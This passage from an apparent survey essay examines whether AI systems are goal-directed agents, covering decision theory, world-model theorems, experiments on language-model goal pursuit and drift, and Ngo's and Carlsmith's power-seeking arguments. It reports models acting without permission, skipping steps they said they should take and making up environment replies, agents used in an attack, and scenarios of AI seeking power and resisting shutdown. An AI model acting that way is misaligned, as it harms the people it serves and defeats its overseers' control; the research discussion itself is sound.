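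A different reply is that the world selects for goal-directed agents. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that coherence arguments give some reason to expect advanced AI to consistently make certain favoured outcomes more likely. For example, a bank that finds its trading program paying for a series of trades that leaves it where it started will replace the program, even if some utility function would justify those trades. The bank decides what counts as a loss, which the theorem does not specify.

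Levine also thinks that competition may favour systems that are well described as maximizing something, even if nobody designed them that way. He adds that developers now train AI agents mainly by reinforcement learning, which scores their actions with an explicit reward. But he warns that a trained system often doesn't end up with the reward as its utility function, especially in situations unlike its training.

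Shah seems to be right about the logic. Selection is a better reason to expect goal-directed AI, but its strength depends on facts about the world. Selection removes inconsistencies that make a system do worse in training or in the market, and it may not remove the others.

### What a doctor's choices reveal

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) start from competence instead of consistent preferences. Their agent has a known utility function and makes a decision in an environment described by a causal influence diagram. They intervene on the environment by fixing a variable, shifting it, hiding some of what the agent observes, or choosing between such changes at random. They tell the agent which change they made, but don't let it practise. The agent's *regret* is how much expected utility it loses compared with the best policy for the changed environment.

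If an agent has low regret under all these changes, we can infer from its choices what it believes the causes are. Levine illustrates this with a choice between two treatments, to which we add probabilities. Suppose an infection is either bacterial or viral. An antibiotic cures only bacterial infections, with probability $a$, and an antiviral cures only viral ones, with probability $b$. A doctor wants to cure as many patients as possible, and we want to know what she believes $a$ and $b$ are.

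We tell her what share of the patients have bacterial infections, but not which patients. When the share is close to zero she prescribes the antiviral, and as we raise it she eventually switches to the antibiotic. If she switches at 40%, the two drugs must seem equally good to her at that point:

$$0.4a = 0.6b$$

So she thinks the antibiotic is 1.5 times as effective against its own kind of infection as the antiviral is. We can find $a$ itself, still without asking her what she believes, by mixing in cases whose outcome we know. We tell her that a share $q$ of the patients have ordinary bacterial infections and the rest have viral infections that the antiviral is certain to cure. By her estimate, the antibiotic now cures a share $qa$ of the patients and the antiviral cures $1-q$. If she switches drugs at $q = 0.625$, then $0.625a = 0.375$, so $a$ is 0.6 and $b$ is $0.6/1.5 = 0.4$.

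Richens and Everitt use the same trick on one pair of interventions after another. If $\Delta$ is the unknown difference in expected utility between two options under one intervention, and $\Delta'$ is the known difference under the other, the agent switches when the first intervention has probability

$$q^*=\left(1-\frac{\Delta}{\Delta'}\right)^{-1}$$

For the doctor, $\Delta$ is 0.6 and $\Delta'$ is −1, which gives 0.625. Fixing every variable except one shows how that variable depends on the others. If changing X then changes the probability of Y, an arrow goes from X to Y. This works even for variables the agent never observes.

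"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" proves that if an agent has no regret across a wide enough range of changes to its environment, its choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities for everything that influences its utility. If the regret is small but not zero, the choices determine an approximate model, which may leave out weak causes and whose errors grow in proportion to the regret. Conversely, anyone with a nearly correct causal model can work out policies with little regret. In rare cases, the agent's choices do not determine the full model. For example, if a variable affects how widely the payoffs vary but not their average, no choice depends on it, so the choices cannot reveal it.

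Richens and Everitt point out that the good regulator theorem of 1970 proves only that some optimal controller acts as a function of the system's state, which could be a trivial function. The theorem is often cited as proof that a good controller must have a model of what it controls. Richens and Everitt's own theorem supports that claim much better, but its conditions are hard to meet. The agent has to cope with changes to every variable in the environment, whereas a thermostat, for example, fails if someone connects it to an air conditioner. The agent's decision also must not change the environment variables that its utility depends on, which holds for labelling images but not for moving boxes. Richens and Everitt expect that they could drop this second condition.

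### Longer goals need better models

The follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), covers agents that do change their environment. It responds to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal one.

The term "world model" has several meanings. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists several kinds, including models of how things change, models that generate video, and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use the term to mean an estimate, for each state and action, of the probability of each possible next state.

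Their environment has a finite number of states. The agent can see which one it is in and can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities don't change. Its goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The *depth* $n$ of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. They prove that such an agent's policy determines each probability $P$ with an error of at most

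$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

We again offer the agent a choice and see where it switches. Suppose we want to know how often a stiff button works. We ask a robot to press it 100 times, and let it choose in advance whether to aim for at most $k$ successes or for more than $k$. If the button works 30% of the time, a competent robot will switch from aiming for more than $k$ to aiming for at most $k$ when $k$ reaches about 30. More presses make the estimate more precise, with the error shrinking in proportion to one over the square root of the number of presses, as it does with sample size in an opinion poll.

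The table gives the largest possible error for an event with a probability of 0.5.

| Depth of goals | Failure rate | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 201 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 51 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| 501 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

The last row is surprising because an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must still know the probabilities fairly well if it can do this for goals with 501 steps.

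An agent that cares only about what happens immediately after its next action needs no world model. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing useful about how likely different outcomes are. Even when an agent performs perfectly on goals of depth 51, its model's error for an event with a probability of 0.001 can be as much as 0.006, six times the probability itself. An agent may therefore be very good at long tasks without knowing how likely it is to cause a rare accident.

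Experiments recovered accurate models even from agents that strongly violated the assumption about failure rates. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to agents that can't see the whole state, to agents with narrower abilities, and to environments and policies that involve chance.

### Where is the world model?

The theorems establish that one can calculate a model of the environment from an agent's choices, which is a weaker claim than the word "contain" may suggest. Levine notes that Richens and Everitt's theorem doesn't show how, or even whether, the agent represents that model internally. The same is true of the follow-up. Similarly, one could work out most of a road map from a book of driving directions between every pair of towns, even if the book had no map in it. A giant lookup table would also "contain"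 a world model in this sense, so the theorems don't solve the agent structure problem.

Finding a representation requires examining a system's internals. Richens and Everitt cite a network that other researchers trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network's activations represented the state of the board. When the researchers changed this representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions unlike any in its training. This is evidence that the network uses a model of the board, and a theorem about the network's choices could not have provided that evidence.

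### Reading off goals and beliefs together

We could work out the doctor's beliefs only because we assumed that she values every cure equally. Suppose instead that she believes each drug has a 40% chance of curing the kind of infection it treats, but values curing a bacterial infection 1.5 times as much as curing a viral one. She would switch at the same points, because only the product of value and probability affects her choice.

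Another doctor would make the same choices even though she wants her patients to stay ill, because she wrongly believes that someone has swapped the labels on the two drugs. Whenever the antibiotic would cure more patients, she believes that the bottle labelled "antiviral" would, so she avoids that bottle and prescribes the antibiotic. As long as she never finds out what happens to her patients, no experiment that offers her a choice between the two bottles will distinguish her from the good doctor. If someone corrects her belief about the labels, she will start prescribing whichever drug cures fewer patients.

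Levine makes the general point that, without further assumptions, nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its world model from its behaviour, because many pairs of goals and models fit equally well. Richens and colleagues note that each existing method takes two of the goal, world model and policy as given and works out the third. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model, and their own method derives a world model from a policy and a goal.

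We can still sometimes infer goals. An agent that sees the results of its actions will probably notice if the labels are wrong, so it's often reasonable to assume that a trained system has accurate beliefs about its training environment. The assumption is weakest in unfamiliar situations, where people most want to know whether a mistake came from a bad goal or a false belief.

### Goals as predictions

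Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, describes an agent without starting from a utility function. The agent tries to make its observations unsurprising, where the *surprise* of an observation with probability $p$ is $-\log p$. Exact Bayesian updating is too expensive for large problems, so the agent chooses from a restricted set of beliefs the one that minimizes its *free energy*:

$$F = \text{distance from the exact Bayesian belief} + \text{surprise at the observation}$$

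The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The second term doesn't depend on the belief, so minimizing free energy means making the belief as close as possible to the correct one.

To act, the agent also needs a goal, which is a probability distribution $g$ over the observations it would like to receive. In Levine's version, it prefers policies with a low value of

$$\mathcal{F}(\pi)=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[-\log g(x_t)\right]-\sum_t I_\pi(z_t;x_t)$$

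The first term is how surprising the agent's future observations $x_t$ would be if $g$ were true. Suppose an animal's goal distribution gives a probability of 0.9 to feeling warm and 0.1 to feeling cold. Feeling warm then has a surprise of 0.15 bits, and feeling cold has a surprise of 3.32 bits. If the animal has a 95% chance of staying warm in a shelter and a 20% chance outside, its expected surprise is 0.31 bits in the shelter and 2.69 bits outside, so it goes in.

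If we define the utility of each observation as $\log g$, the shelter has an expected utility of −0.31 and the outdoors −2.69, so maximizing utility leads to the same choice. Levine points out that, conversely, any bounded utility function on observations can be written as $\log g$ plus a constant.

The theories differ in the second term, which is the amount of information, on average, that the next observation will provide about the hidden state of the world $z_t$. If the animal thinks a predator is equally likely to be in either of two caves, and one look would reveal which one, the look gets a bonus of one bit. An ideal utility maximizer would also look, but only after working out how the information would help later. The bonus takes less computation than this planning, but it is an imperfect substitute because it also rewards information that will never be useful.

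A well-known objection is that an agent trying to avoid surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. An agent that only wanted its observations to match its own predictions would do this. The standard answer is that the room offers no information and is surprising under the goal distribution. For example, an animal that "expects" to be well fed will soon be very surprised there. This answer works, but the goal distribution now serves as a utility function, and its origin still has to be explained.

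Wilson and colleagues claim that active inference includes expected utility theory as a special case and guarantees that an agent is rational relative to its model. They attribute unexpected behavior to wrong beliefs, unusual preferences or a bad model, and never to how the agent decides. This is reasonable as a design principle, but as a claim about systems that nobody designed this way, it has the same weakness that Shah found in utility theory, because one can always adjust the beliefs and preferences to fit the behavior.

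They also propose a measure of agency called *empowerment*, which is the most information that an agent's actions could carry about its later observations. If each of three actions reliably leads to a different observation, empowerment is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits. If all three lead to the same observation, it is zero. They use a simulated maze with cheese, an electric shock and a cue to distinguish agents with zero, intermediate and high agency. But empowerment measures how much an agent could control, so even a capable agent would score close to zero in a locked room.

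### When can we interpret a machine as solving a problem?

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask when we are entitled to attribute beliefs and goals to a physical machine. A *POMDP* (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which an agent sees only clues about the true state, and its actions affect both the state and its rewards. Their machine has an internal state, takes inputs and produces an output that depends on its state. We can interpret it as solving a POMDP if we can assign a belief to each of its internal states in such a way that two conditions hold:

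- Whenever an input changes the machine's state, the new state's belief is the one that Bayes's rule gives for the old belief and that input.
- The machine's output is always the best action, given its belief and the rewards.

Their example comes from a 1978 paper by Edward Sondik. The machine stores a number $m$ between 0 and 1, and gives output 1 if $m$ is below 0.1188 and output 2 otherwise. If $m$ is 0.5 and the machine receives input 1, its formula changes $m$ to 1.8 − 72/62.5 = 0.648. Now interpret $m$ as the machine's belief that a hidden state is A and not B. In the POMDP, the machine's last action leaves a 45% chance of A, and input 1 appears 90% of the time in A and 40% of the time in B. By Bayes's rule, the probability of A is

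$$\frac{0.45\times0.9}{0.45\times0.9+0.55\times0.4}=0.648$$

So the formula, which doesn't mention beliefs, updates them correctly. (The payoffs that Biehl and Virgo list as rewards have to be costs. In state A they give 4 for output 1 and 0 for output 2, but a machine certain of A produces output 2. The beliefs are the same either way.)

The beliefs have to be consistent but needn't be true. The hidden state doesn't have to exist, and the test doesn't involve the machine's real surroundings. This is useful for distinguishing an agent with a wrong model from something that isn't an agent, but it makes the definition very permissive. Any deterministic machine with finitely many inputs can be interpreted as believing in a hidden state that always matches its own internal state, and as getting a reward of 1 for whatever output it produces. Under that interpretation, its beliefs update correctly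 and its outputs are optimal. Even a thermostat passes, so Shah's objection applies again unless we also require the interpretation to be simple or to predict something.

The definition is also too strict, because Biehl and Virgo require exact Bayesian updating. A system that only approximates it doesn't qualify, except under a contrived interpretation like this one. They present the definition as an example of the kind of answer they are looking for, and accept that other notions of agent are possible.

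### When the agent is part of its world

All these results assume that the agent is separate from its environment and exchanges only inputs and outputs with it. Real agents are made of the same stuff as their environment. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant call this *embedded agency*, and it creates several problems for the theorems.

One problem is where to draw the boundary between an agent and its environment. Biehl and Virgo acknowledge that before we can say which physical systems are agents, we may need to explain how to pick out a system from a universe in which everything is causally connected. They avoid the question by starting with a machine whose inputs and outputs are already labelled. A program that keeps notes in files and can edit its own code has no obvious boundary.

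An embedded agent is also too small to hold a complete model of a world that includes itself, let alone a probability for every possibility. Suppose a world consists of a machine with 10 bits of memory and a single light that is on or off. The machine has 1,024 possible states and the world has 2,048, so the machine can't have a different state for every state of the world.

It's also unclear how an embedded agent should reason about actions it won't take. Demski and Garrabrant discuss a program that knows its own source code and has to choose between 5 dollars and 10 dollars. The program first looks for a proof of the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get nothing", and takes the 5 if it finds one. Finding the proof would make the statement true, because the program would then not take the 10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false first half counts as true.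 Löb's theorem implies that if a system of arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. So the proof exists, and the program takes the smaller sum through logically valid reasoning.

Löb's theorem can also produce a good result. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both would be better off if neither did. Levine describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent, whose code it can read, will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's. If a proof existed that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. A FairBot also never cooperates with an opponent that betrays it, provided that arithmetic proves only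 truths about the programs.

A real program doesn't have time to search for proofs indefinitely, so it also needs a way to guess. Levine describes one called logical induction, which gives each unproved mathematical statement a price, like a share, and keeps adjusting the prices as new proofs arrive. The prices must be good enough that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. They give an agent sensible degrees of confidence about what it or another program will do, before it can prove the answer. The agent still needs another way to decide what would have happened if it had taken the 10 dollars.

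## Do language models have goals by these measures?

Language models fall well short of the ideal agents in those theorems, so researchers have to find out by experiment whether the models pursue goals. In most experiments, researchers write a goal into a model's instructions and see what it does. If the model does badly, it either wasn't pursuing the goal or wasn't able to achieve it.

### Using the abilities it has

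Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures, including maximum entropy goal-directedness, mix up trying and being able. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and score it as

$$\text{GD}=\frac{R_{\text{actual}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}}-R_{\text{random}}}$$

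Here $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average result, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the average result of acting at random, and $R_{\text{able}}$ is the result the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means the model does as well as it can, even if its results are poor.

To estimate $R_{\text{able}}$, Everitt and colleagues test the model separately on the parts of a task. In the simplest task, the model has to build the tallest two-block tower it can. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but a reading is typically wrong by 10% of the block's height, so measuring a block accurately takes several readings. They first ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, and record its errors. They then simulate a builder who makes errors of the same size and always stacks the two blocks that seem tallest.

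Suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 10 cm tall. A random pair makes a tower of 16 cm on average, and the best pair makes one of 18 cm. If a model's towers average 17.2 cm, but it measures single blocks accurately enough to average 17.6 cm, it scores (17.2 − 16)/(17.6 − 16) = 0.75. Another model might build equally tall towers but measure less accurately, so that 17.2 cm is the highest average it could reach. It would score 1 because, unlike the first model, it is using all of its ability.

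In the other tasks, the model has to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one version, it only has to say which blocks go in each tower. In another, it also has to build the towers, while random actions sometimes replace its own and passages from Wikipedia interrupt it. In the last version, it also has to measure the blocks.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Every model measured blocks fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building specified towers, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan the towers. The Gemini models usually did better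 when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time, so longer conversations weren't the main cause of their drop in performance.

According to *GDM paper*, a forum post about the study, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 score over 95%, and even GPT-4 scores over 70%. Everitt and colleagues emphasise that most models fall short of 100%, but the post concludes that the test is nearly saturated and can't show whether later models are more goal-directed than Claude 3.7. Both readings are fair, but the second matters more now. The published scores stop at models from early 2025, and they exclude models that reason at length before acting, because these models often made up the environment's replies.

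The method separates trying from being able only if a model tries hard on the separate parts. If it is careless there too, $R_{\text{able}}$ falls and its score rises, so a model that was equally careless at everything could score 1. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks require less motivation than long ones. A model could also score badly because it didn't see how the parts fit together, though they checked the transcripts and found that models nearly always had the right idea. (All the tasks with two towers needed a hint that the first arrangement a model thought of might not be the best.)

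Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that taking ability into account might handle their example of a stone that craves cheese. But the stone's score under the formula is undefined (zero divided by zero), because its best result is the same as its random one.

A low score doesn't mean that a model has no goals, either, because Everitt and colleagues measure only how far it pursues the goal in the prompt. If developers trained a model to keep its answers short, for example, it might measure each block only once because it is pursuing brevity at the expense of the tower.

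Models that scored well on one task tended to score well on the others, and most of them also rebuilt a tower more persistently when it kept falling. How fully a model uses its abilities therefore seems to be a fairly stable trait, but prompts can change it. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

### Keeping a goal under pressure

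A system could pursue a goal with full effort for ten minutes and then drop it. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation, told a model either to maximize profits or to minimize carbon emissions. The profitable stocks were the polluting ones, so the model couldn't do both. It then received news reports and emails from dissatisfied investors that favoured the other goal but did not tell it to switch.

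The drift score compares the share of the budget that goes to the right stocks under pressure with the share in a run without pressure. If the share is 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the drift is 0.2. All four models drifted to some extent. With a plain instruction to maximize profits, their drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

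Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, which hardly drifted in 30 rounds of trading. They then had the newer models continue from a transcript in which an older model, GPT-4o mini, had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on usually identified the right goal but had trouble getting back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

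In another experiment, each model pursued profit for 15 rounds, and the researchers then rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing profit. With reasoning, Claude usually switched to the new goal.

These models resisted messages that argued for a different goal, but some continued a pattern of trades that served such a goal. Giving the system prompt too little authority doesn't seem to explain this. When a user's message directly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except the two GPT-5 models, yet it was one of the worst at recovering from the transcript.

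Some of the drift may not be a change of goal. In one version, several models put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they already held, which looks more like failing to finish the task. GPT-5-mini had a similar problem until the prompt stated that the budget included existing stocks. Menon and colleagues ran each trading experiment only ten times, and the effect of inheriting a transcript was very different when they simulated an emergency room instead of a fund.

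### Random mistakes and consistent ones

If a model had a goal of its own that conflicted with its instructions, its mistakes would probably lean in one direction. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) tests for this by giving a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and dividing its error into bias and variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same squared error, but its average answer is right, so all of its error is variance. The share of error that comes from variance, which the paper calls *error-incoherence*, is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

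Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning and the number of actions it took. Hard questions take longer, which explains some of this, but error-incoherence was also higher in longer attempts at the same question than in shorter ones. Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions, but not on the hardest. The researchers expect future failures to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

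That prediction goes well beyond the measurements, which cover only errors. If a model does what its instructions require 99 times out of 100 and otherwise fails at random, nearly all its error is variance, yet it pursues its goal very reliably. A wrong answer to a science question also usually comes from ignorance, not a rival goal. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that a typical failure of these models reveals a hidden aim.

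*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) varied 12 features of 11 test environments and measured how each feature affected the tendency of 23 language models to act without permission. Six of the features were strategic and six were not. The two kinds explained the models' behaviour about equally well, though one would expect the strategic ones to matter most to a system that was working out how to achieve its goals. The strategic features mattered neither more nor less in more capable models. There was some evidence that models are becoming more sensitive to conflicts between goals.

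### Maps and plans inside a model

Behaviour alone may not distinguish a model that has lost track of where its goal is from one that isn't trying to reach it, so some researchers have looked at activations. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) reasoned that pursuing rare rewards takes more foresight than pursuing frequent ones. They trained versions of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems, some with feedback on every token and some with feedback on a single random token. A classifier learned to distinguish these versions by their activations, and it also correctly ranked versions trained on a different set of problems. But feedback on a random token isn't much like a distant goal, and the classifier may have detected only how much feedback each version received.

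Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined both kinds of evidence. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids of various sizes to a goal square. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time. In 7-by-7 grids, 97% of its steps were on a shortest path, compared with 79% in 15-by-15 grids. The share was 100% in grids without obstacles and 67% in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just responding to how particular grids looked.

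When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong steps were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games. Someone who tested only for the goal in the prompt would count these steps as ordinary mistakes, but the model seems to have been heading for the key.

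They then trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. Before the model began to reason, the probe labelled about 75% of squares correctly. On average it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it often missed walls.

The decoded maps only partly explained the model's actions. About 82.5% of its steps were the best available on the decoded map, slightly fewer than the roughly 87% that were the best available on the real grid. The map was more useful for explaining mistakes, since 58% of the steps that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues attribute many of the model's failures to a faulty picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Some of the matches must be coincidences, because there are only four possible moves and often two of them lead towards the goal. When Arghal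 and colleagues allowed for several likely positions of the model and the goal, the maps explained more steps than the real grid did, but a looser test would have counted more steps as explained in any case.

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards. It got all five of the first moves right at most 7.3% of the time, using activations from before reasoning. Random guessing would get about 0.1%, but this is a weak baseline because routes often repeat the same move. The accuracy of the decoded map also fell after reasoning, from 75% to 60%. Perhaps the model retains less information about the whole map as it chooses its next move.

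Arghal and colleagues also replaced activations with ones from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different place. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Changing one layer at the positions where the probes had found the map had no effect. So it remains unclear whether the model uses the map in the form that the probes found. In chess and Sokoban networks, by contrast, researchers could change a move by changing the plan behind it. Even if the model does use the map, a representation of where the goal is resembles a belief more than a desire to get there.

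### Whose goal is it?

A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that language models have goals. A language model learns from all kinds of text, so it can write as a cautious banker, a villain or a helpful assistant would. On this view, a model that seems to pursue a goal is only playing a character. An actor who plays Macbeth doesn't want to be king of Scotland, and similarly the desire for profit belongs to the fund manager in the simulation, not to the model.

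The trading experiments partly support this view. A model's weights are the numbers set by training, and they don't change during a conversation. The same weights produced a fund manager whose goal was profit or one whose goal was low emissions, depending on a few words in the prompt. Some models took their goal from someone else's transcript. The goal is therefore in the text by the test of retargetability, since it is easy to change there.

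The reply is that a character still acts on the world if the model plays it consistently. If someone connected the simulated fund to a real stock exchange, the fund manager's orders would move real money. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would have been just as real if the agents had only been playing hackers. The comparison with actors also overlooks that acting is safe because actors have aims of their own. The actor who stabs Duncan uses a blunt dagger because of such aims, such as staying out of prison. If a model has no aims beyond those of the character it plays, there may be nothing to restrain the character. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests in any role, but a refusal that persists across every role begins to look like a goal of the model.

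This reply is convincing about harm, but the sceptic's distinction still matters for prediction. A character's goal can disappear when the prompt changes, so good behaviour in one role is weak evidence about behaviour in another. A goal in the weights should show up in many roles, so it's important to know which kind of goal each experiment measured.

| Experiment | What it measured |
|---|---|
| Everitt and colleagues, block towers | The model with its instructions and available actions |
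| Arike and colleagues, trading under pressure | The model with its tools and instructions |
| Menon and colleagues, inherited transcripts | The model with its tools and instructions, partway through one conversation |
| Hägele and colleagues, repeated tasks | The same weights over many separate attempts, with tools for programming |
| Järviniemi and colleagues, changed circumstances | The model with its instructions and surroundings |
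| Xu and Rivera, trained versions | The effect of training on the weights, seen through activations |
| Arghal and colleagues, routes through grids | The model with its instructions |
| Arghal and colleagues, maps and plans | Activations at particular moments in one conversation |

The stable ranking that Everitt and colleagues found is the best evidence here of a property of a model's weights, but it concerns how hard the model pursues a goal, not which goal it has. To look for a goal in the weights, one could give a model many different roles without stating a goal in the prompt, and check whether its choices consistently favour the same outcomes.

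## Do the risks from AI depend on its being an agent?

The best-known arguments about dangerous AI concern systems that pursue goals. Those arguments would fail if AI systems turned out to have no real goals, or if people could get the same benefits from systems without goals. Other arguments would still apply, because they describe how economies and institutions could go wrong even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

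### Six features of a goal-directed agent

In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes three ways in which AI systems might gain too much power over people. The systems might seek power as a means to other goals, they might want it for its own sake, or people might give it to them. Most of the debate has been about power as a means. The argument that AI systems would seek power for this reason relies on Bostrom's thesis of *instrumental convergence*, that certain things, such as resources, better technology and staying in operation, help with a wide range of final goals.

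The thesis implies danger only from some systems. A robot whose goal is to finish vacuuming a room by noon gains nothing from acquiring a factory. To be dangerous, a system must have goals large enough for power to help, and it must pursue power even when this leads to extreme outcomes. Ngo breaks these conditions down into six features. The last column of the table shows how the argument can fail if a system lacks one of them.

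| Feature | What it means | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | The system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world | It doesn't notice that someone could switch it off |
| Planning | It considers many courses of action, including long ones | It never comes across the plans that involve gaining power |
| Consequentialism | It judges plans by their outcomes | It finds such a plan but rejects it for breaking a rule |
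| Scale | Its choices depend on effects that are far away or far in the future | Power takes too long to pay off |
| Coherence | The whole system works towards one plan | Its parts get in each other's way |
| Flexibility | It adapts its plans as circumstances change | An unexpected obstacle is enough to stop it |

Each feature comes in degrees, and Ngo doesn't claim that the list is complete. A calculator probably has none of them. A satellite navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent, since it sends drivers around traffic jams. Whether an AI seeks influence also depends on its goals. A highly agentic AI that wanted to remain subordinate to humans might never seek influence, while one that valued power for its own sake might seek it even if it had only a few of the six features.

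Someone who accepts this list can expect AI to become extremely intelligent and still doubt that it will seek power. Ngo thinks agency won't develop unless training selects for it. The human visual system, for example, does very sophisticated work without being very goal-directed. But training in a complicated environment will tend to favour systems that think about the long-term effects of their actions.

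Scale is the hardest feature to explain in this way, because training tasks are much smaller and shorter than the tasks people care about. Ngo answers that goals can generalise. Some people try to influence the whole world for centuries, although evolution never selected their ancestors to care about anything so distant. This makes large-scale goals in AI possible, but it doesn't show that they are likely.

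### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out a more explicit argument, about systems with three properties:

- *Advanced capability.* They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- *Agentic planning.* They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
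- *Strategic awareness.* Those models represent fairly accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

The argument has six premises about the period up to 2070, and each assumes the ones before it:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use.
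4. Some of them will seek power in unintended ways and cause great damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth in total.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

If nobody can build systems with all three properties, premise 1 is false. If people can build them but have little reason to, premise 2 is false. It's more informative to consider systems with only two of the properties. A system without advanced capability might try to seize power, but people could probably stop it before premise 5 came true. If a system lacked strategic awareness, its model of the world wouldn't include how power could help it, so premise 4 would fail. AlphaGo, for example, plans well but models only a Go board. Premise 4 would also fail for a system without agentic planning, which might be able to explain in detail how governments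 fall but would never use that knowledge to choose its actions.

Carlsmith contrasts a power-seeking system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to avoid being cleaned up. He expects the harm from a system that doesn't seek power to be limited by the power it already has, and he thinks people would have a much better chance of noticing and correcting it.

Carlsmith deliberately defines agentic planning loosely. A planner doesn't need an explicit objective, constant goals, or behavior that can be described as maximizing expected utility, so the argument doesn't depend on theorems about coherent preferences. A system qualifies if it comes close enough to planning for the same predictions to work. Carlsmith excludes thermostats, bottle caps and balls rolling downhill. He says that being unclear about these abstractions is one of the most likely ways for such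 arguments to mislead. He first put the chance that all six premises are true at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in 2022, but these are rough personal estimates.

### Can people avoid agency or divide it up?

Carlsmith gives several reasons why people might not need systems of this kind. Translating a text or classifying a protein doesn't seem to require strategic awareness, and specialised systems may need less of it than general ones. Eric Drexler developed this idea furthest, in a 2019 report on what he called comprehensive AI services. He suggested that superintelligence might consist of many systems that each do a narrow task. One service might design a bridge and another might check the design for faults, and neither would need a goal beyond its own task.

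The services together could amount to one big agent, but they needn't. Drexler rejects the assumption that people must treat a collection of AI agents as a single agent. For example, two systems that criticise each other's proposals can be useful to a client because they don't cooperate. But Carlsmith's definition explicitly allows for a planner made of many parts that don't plan, so whether the services form an agent depends largely on how they are connected.

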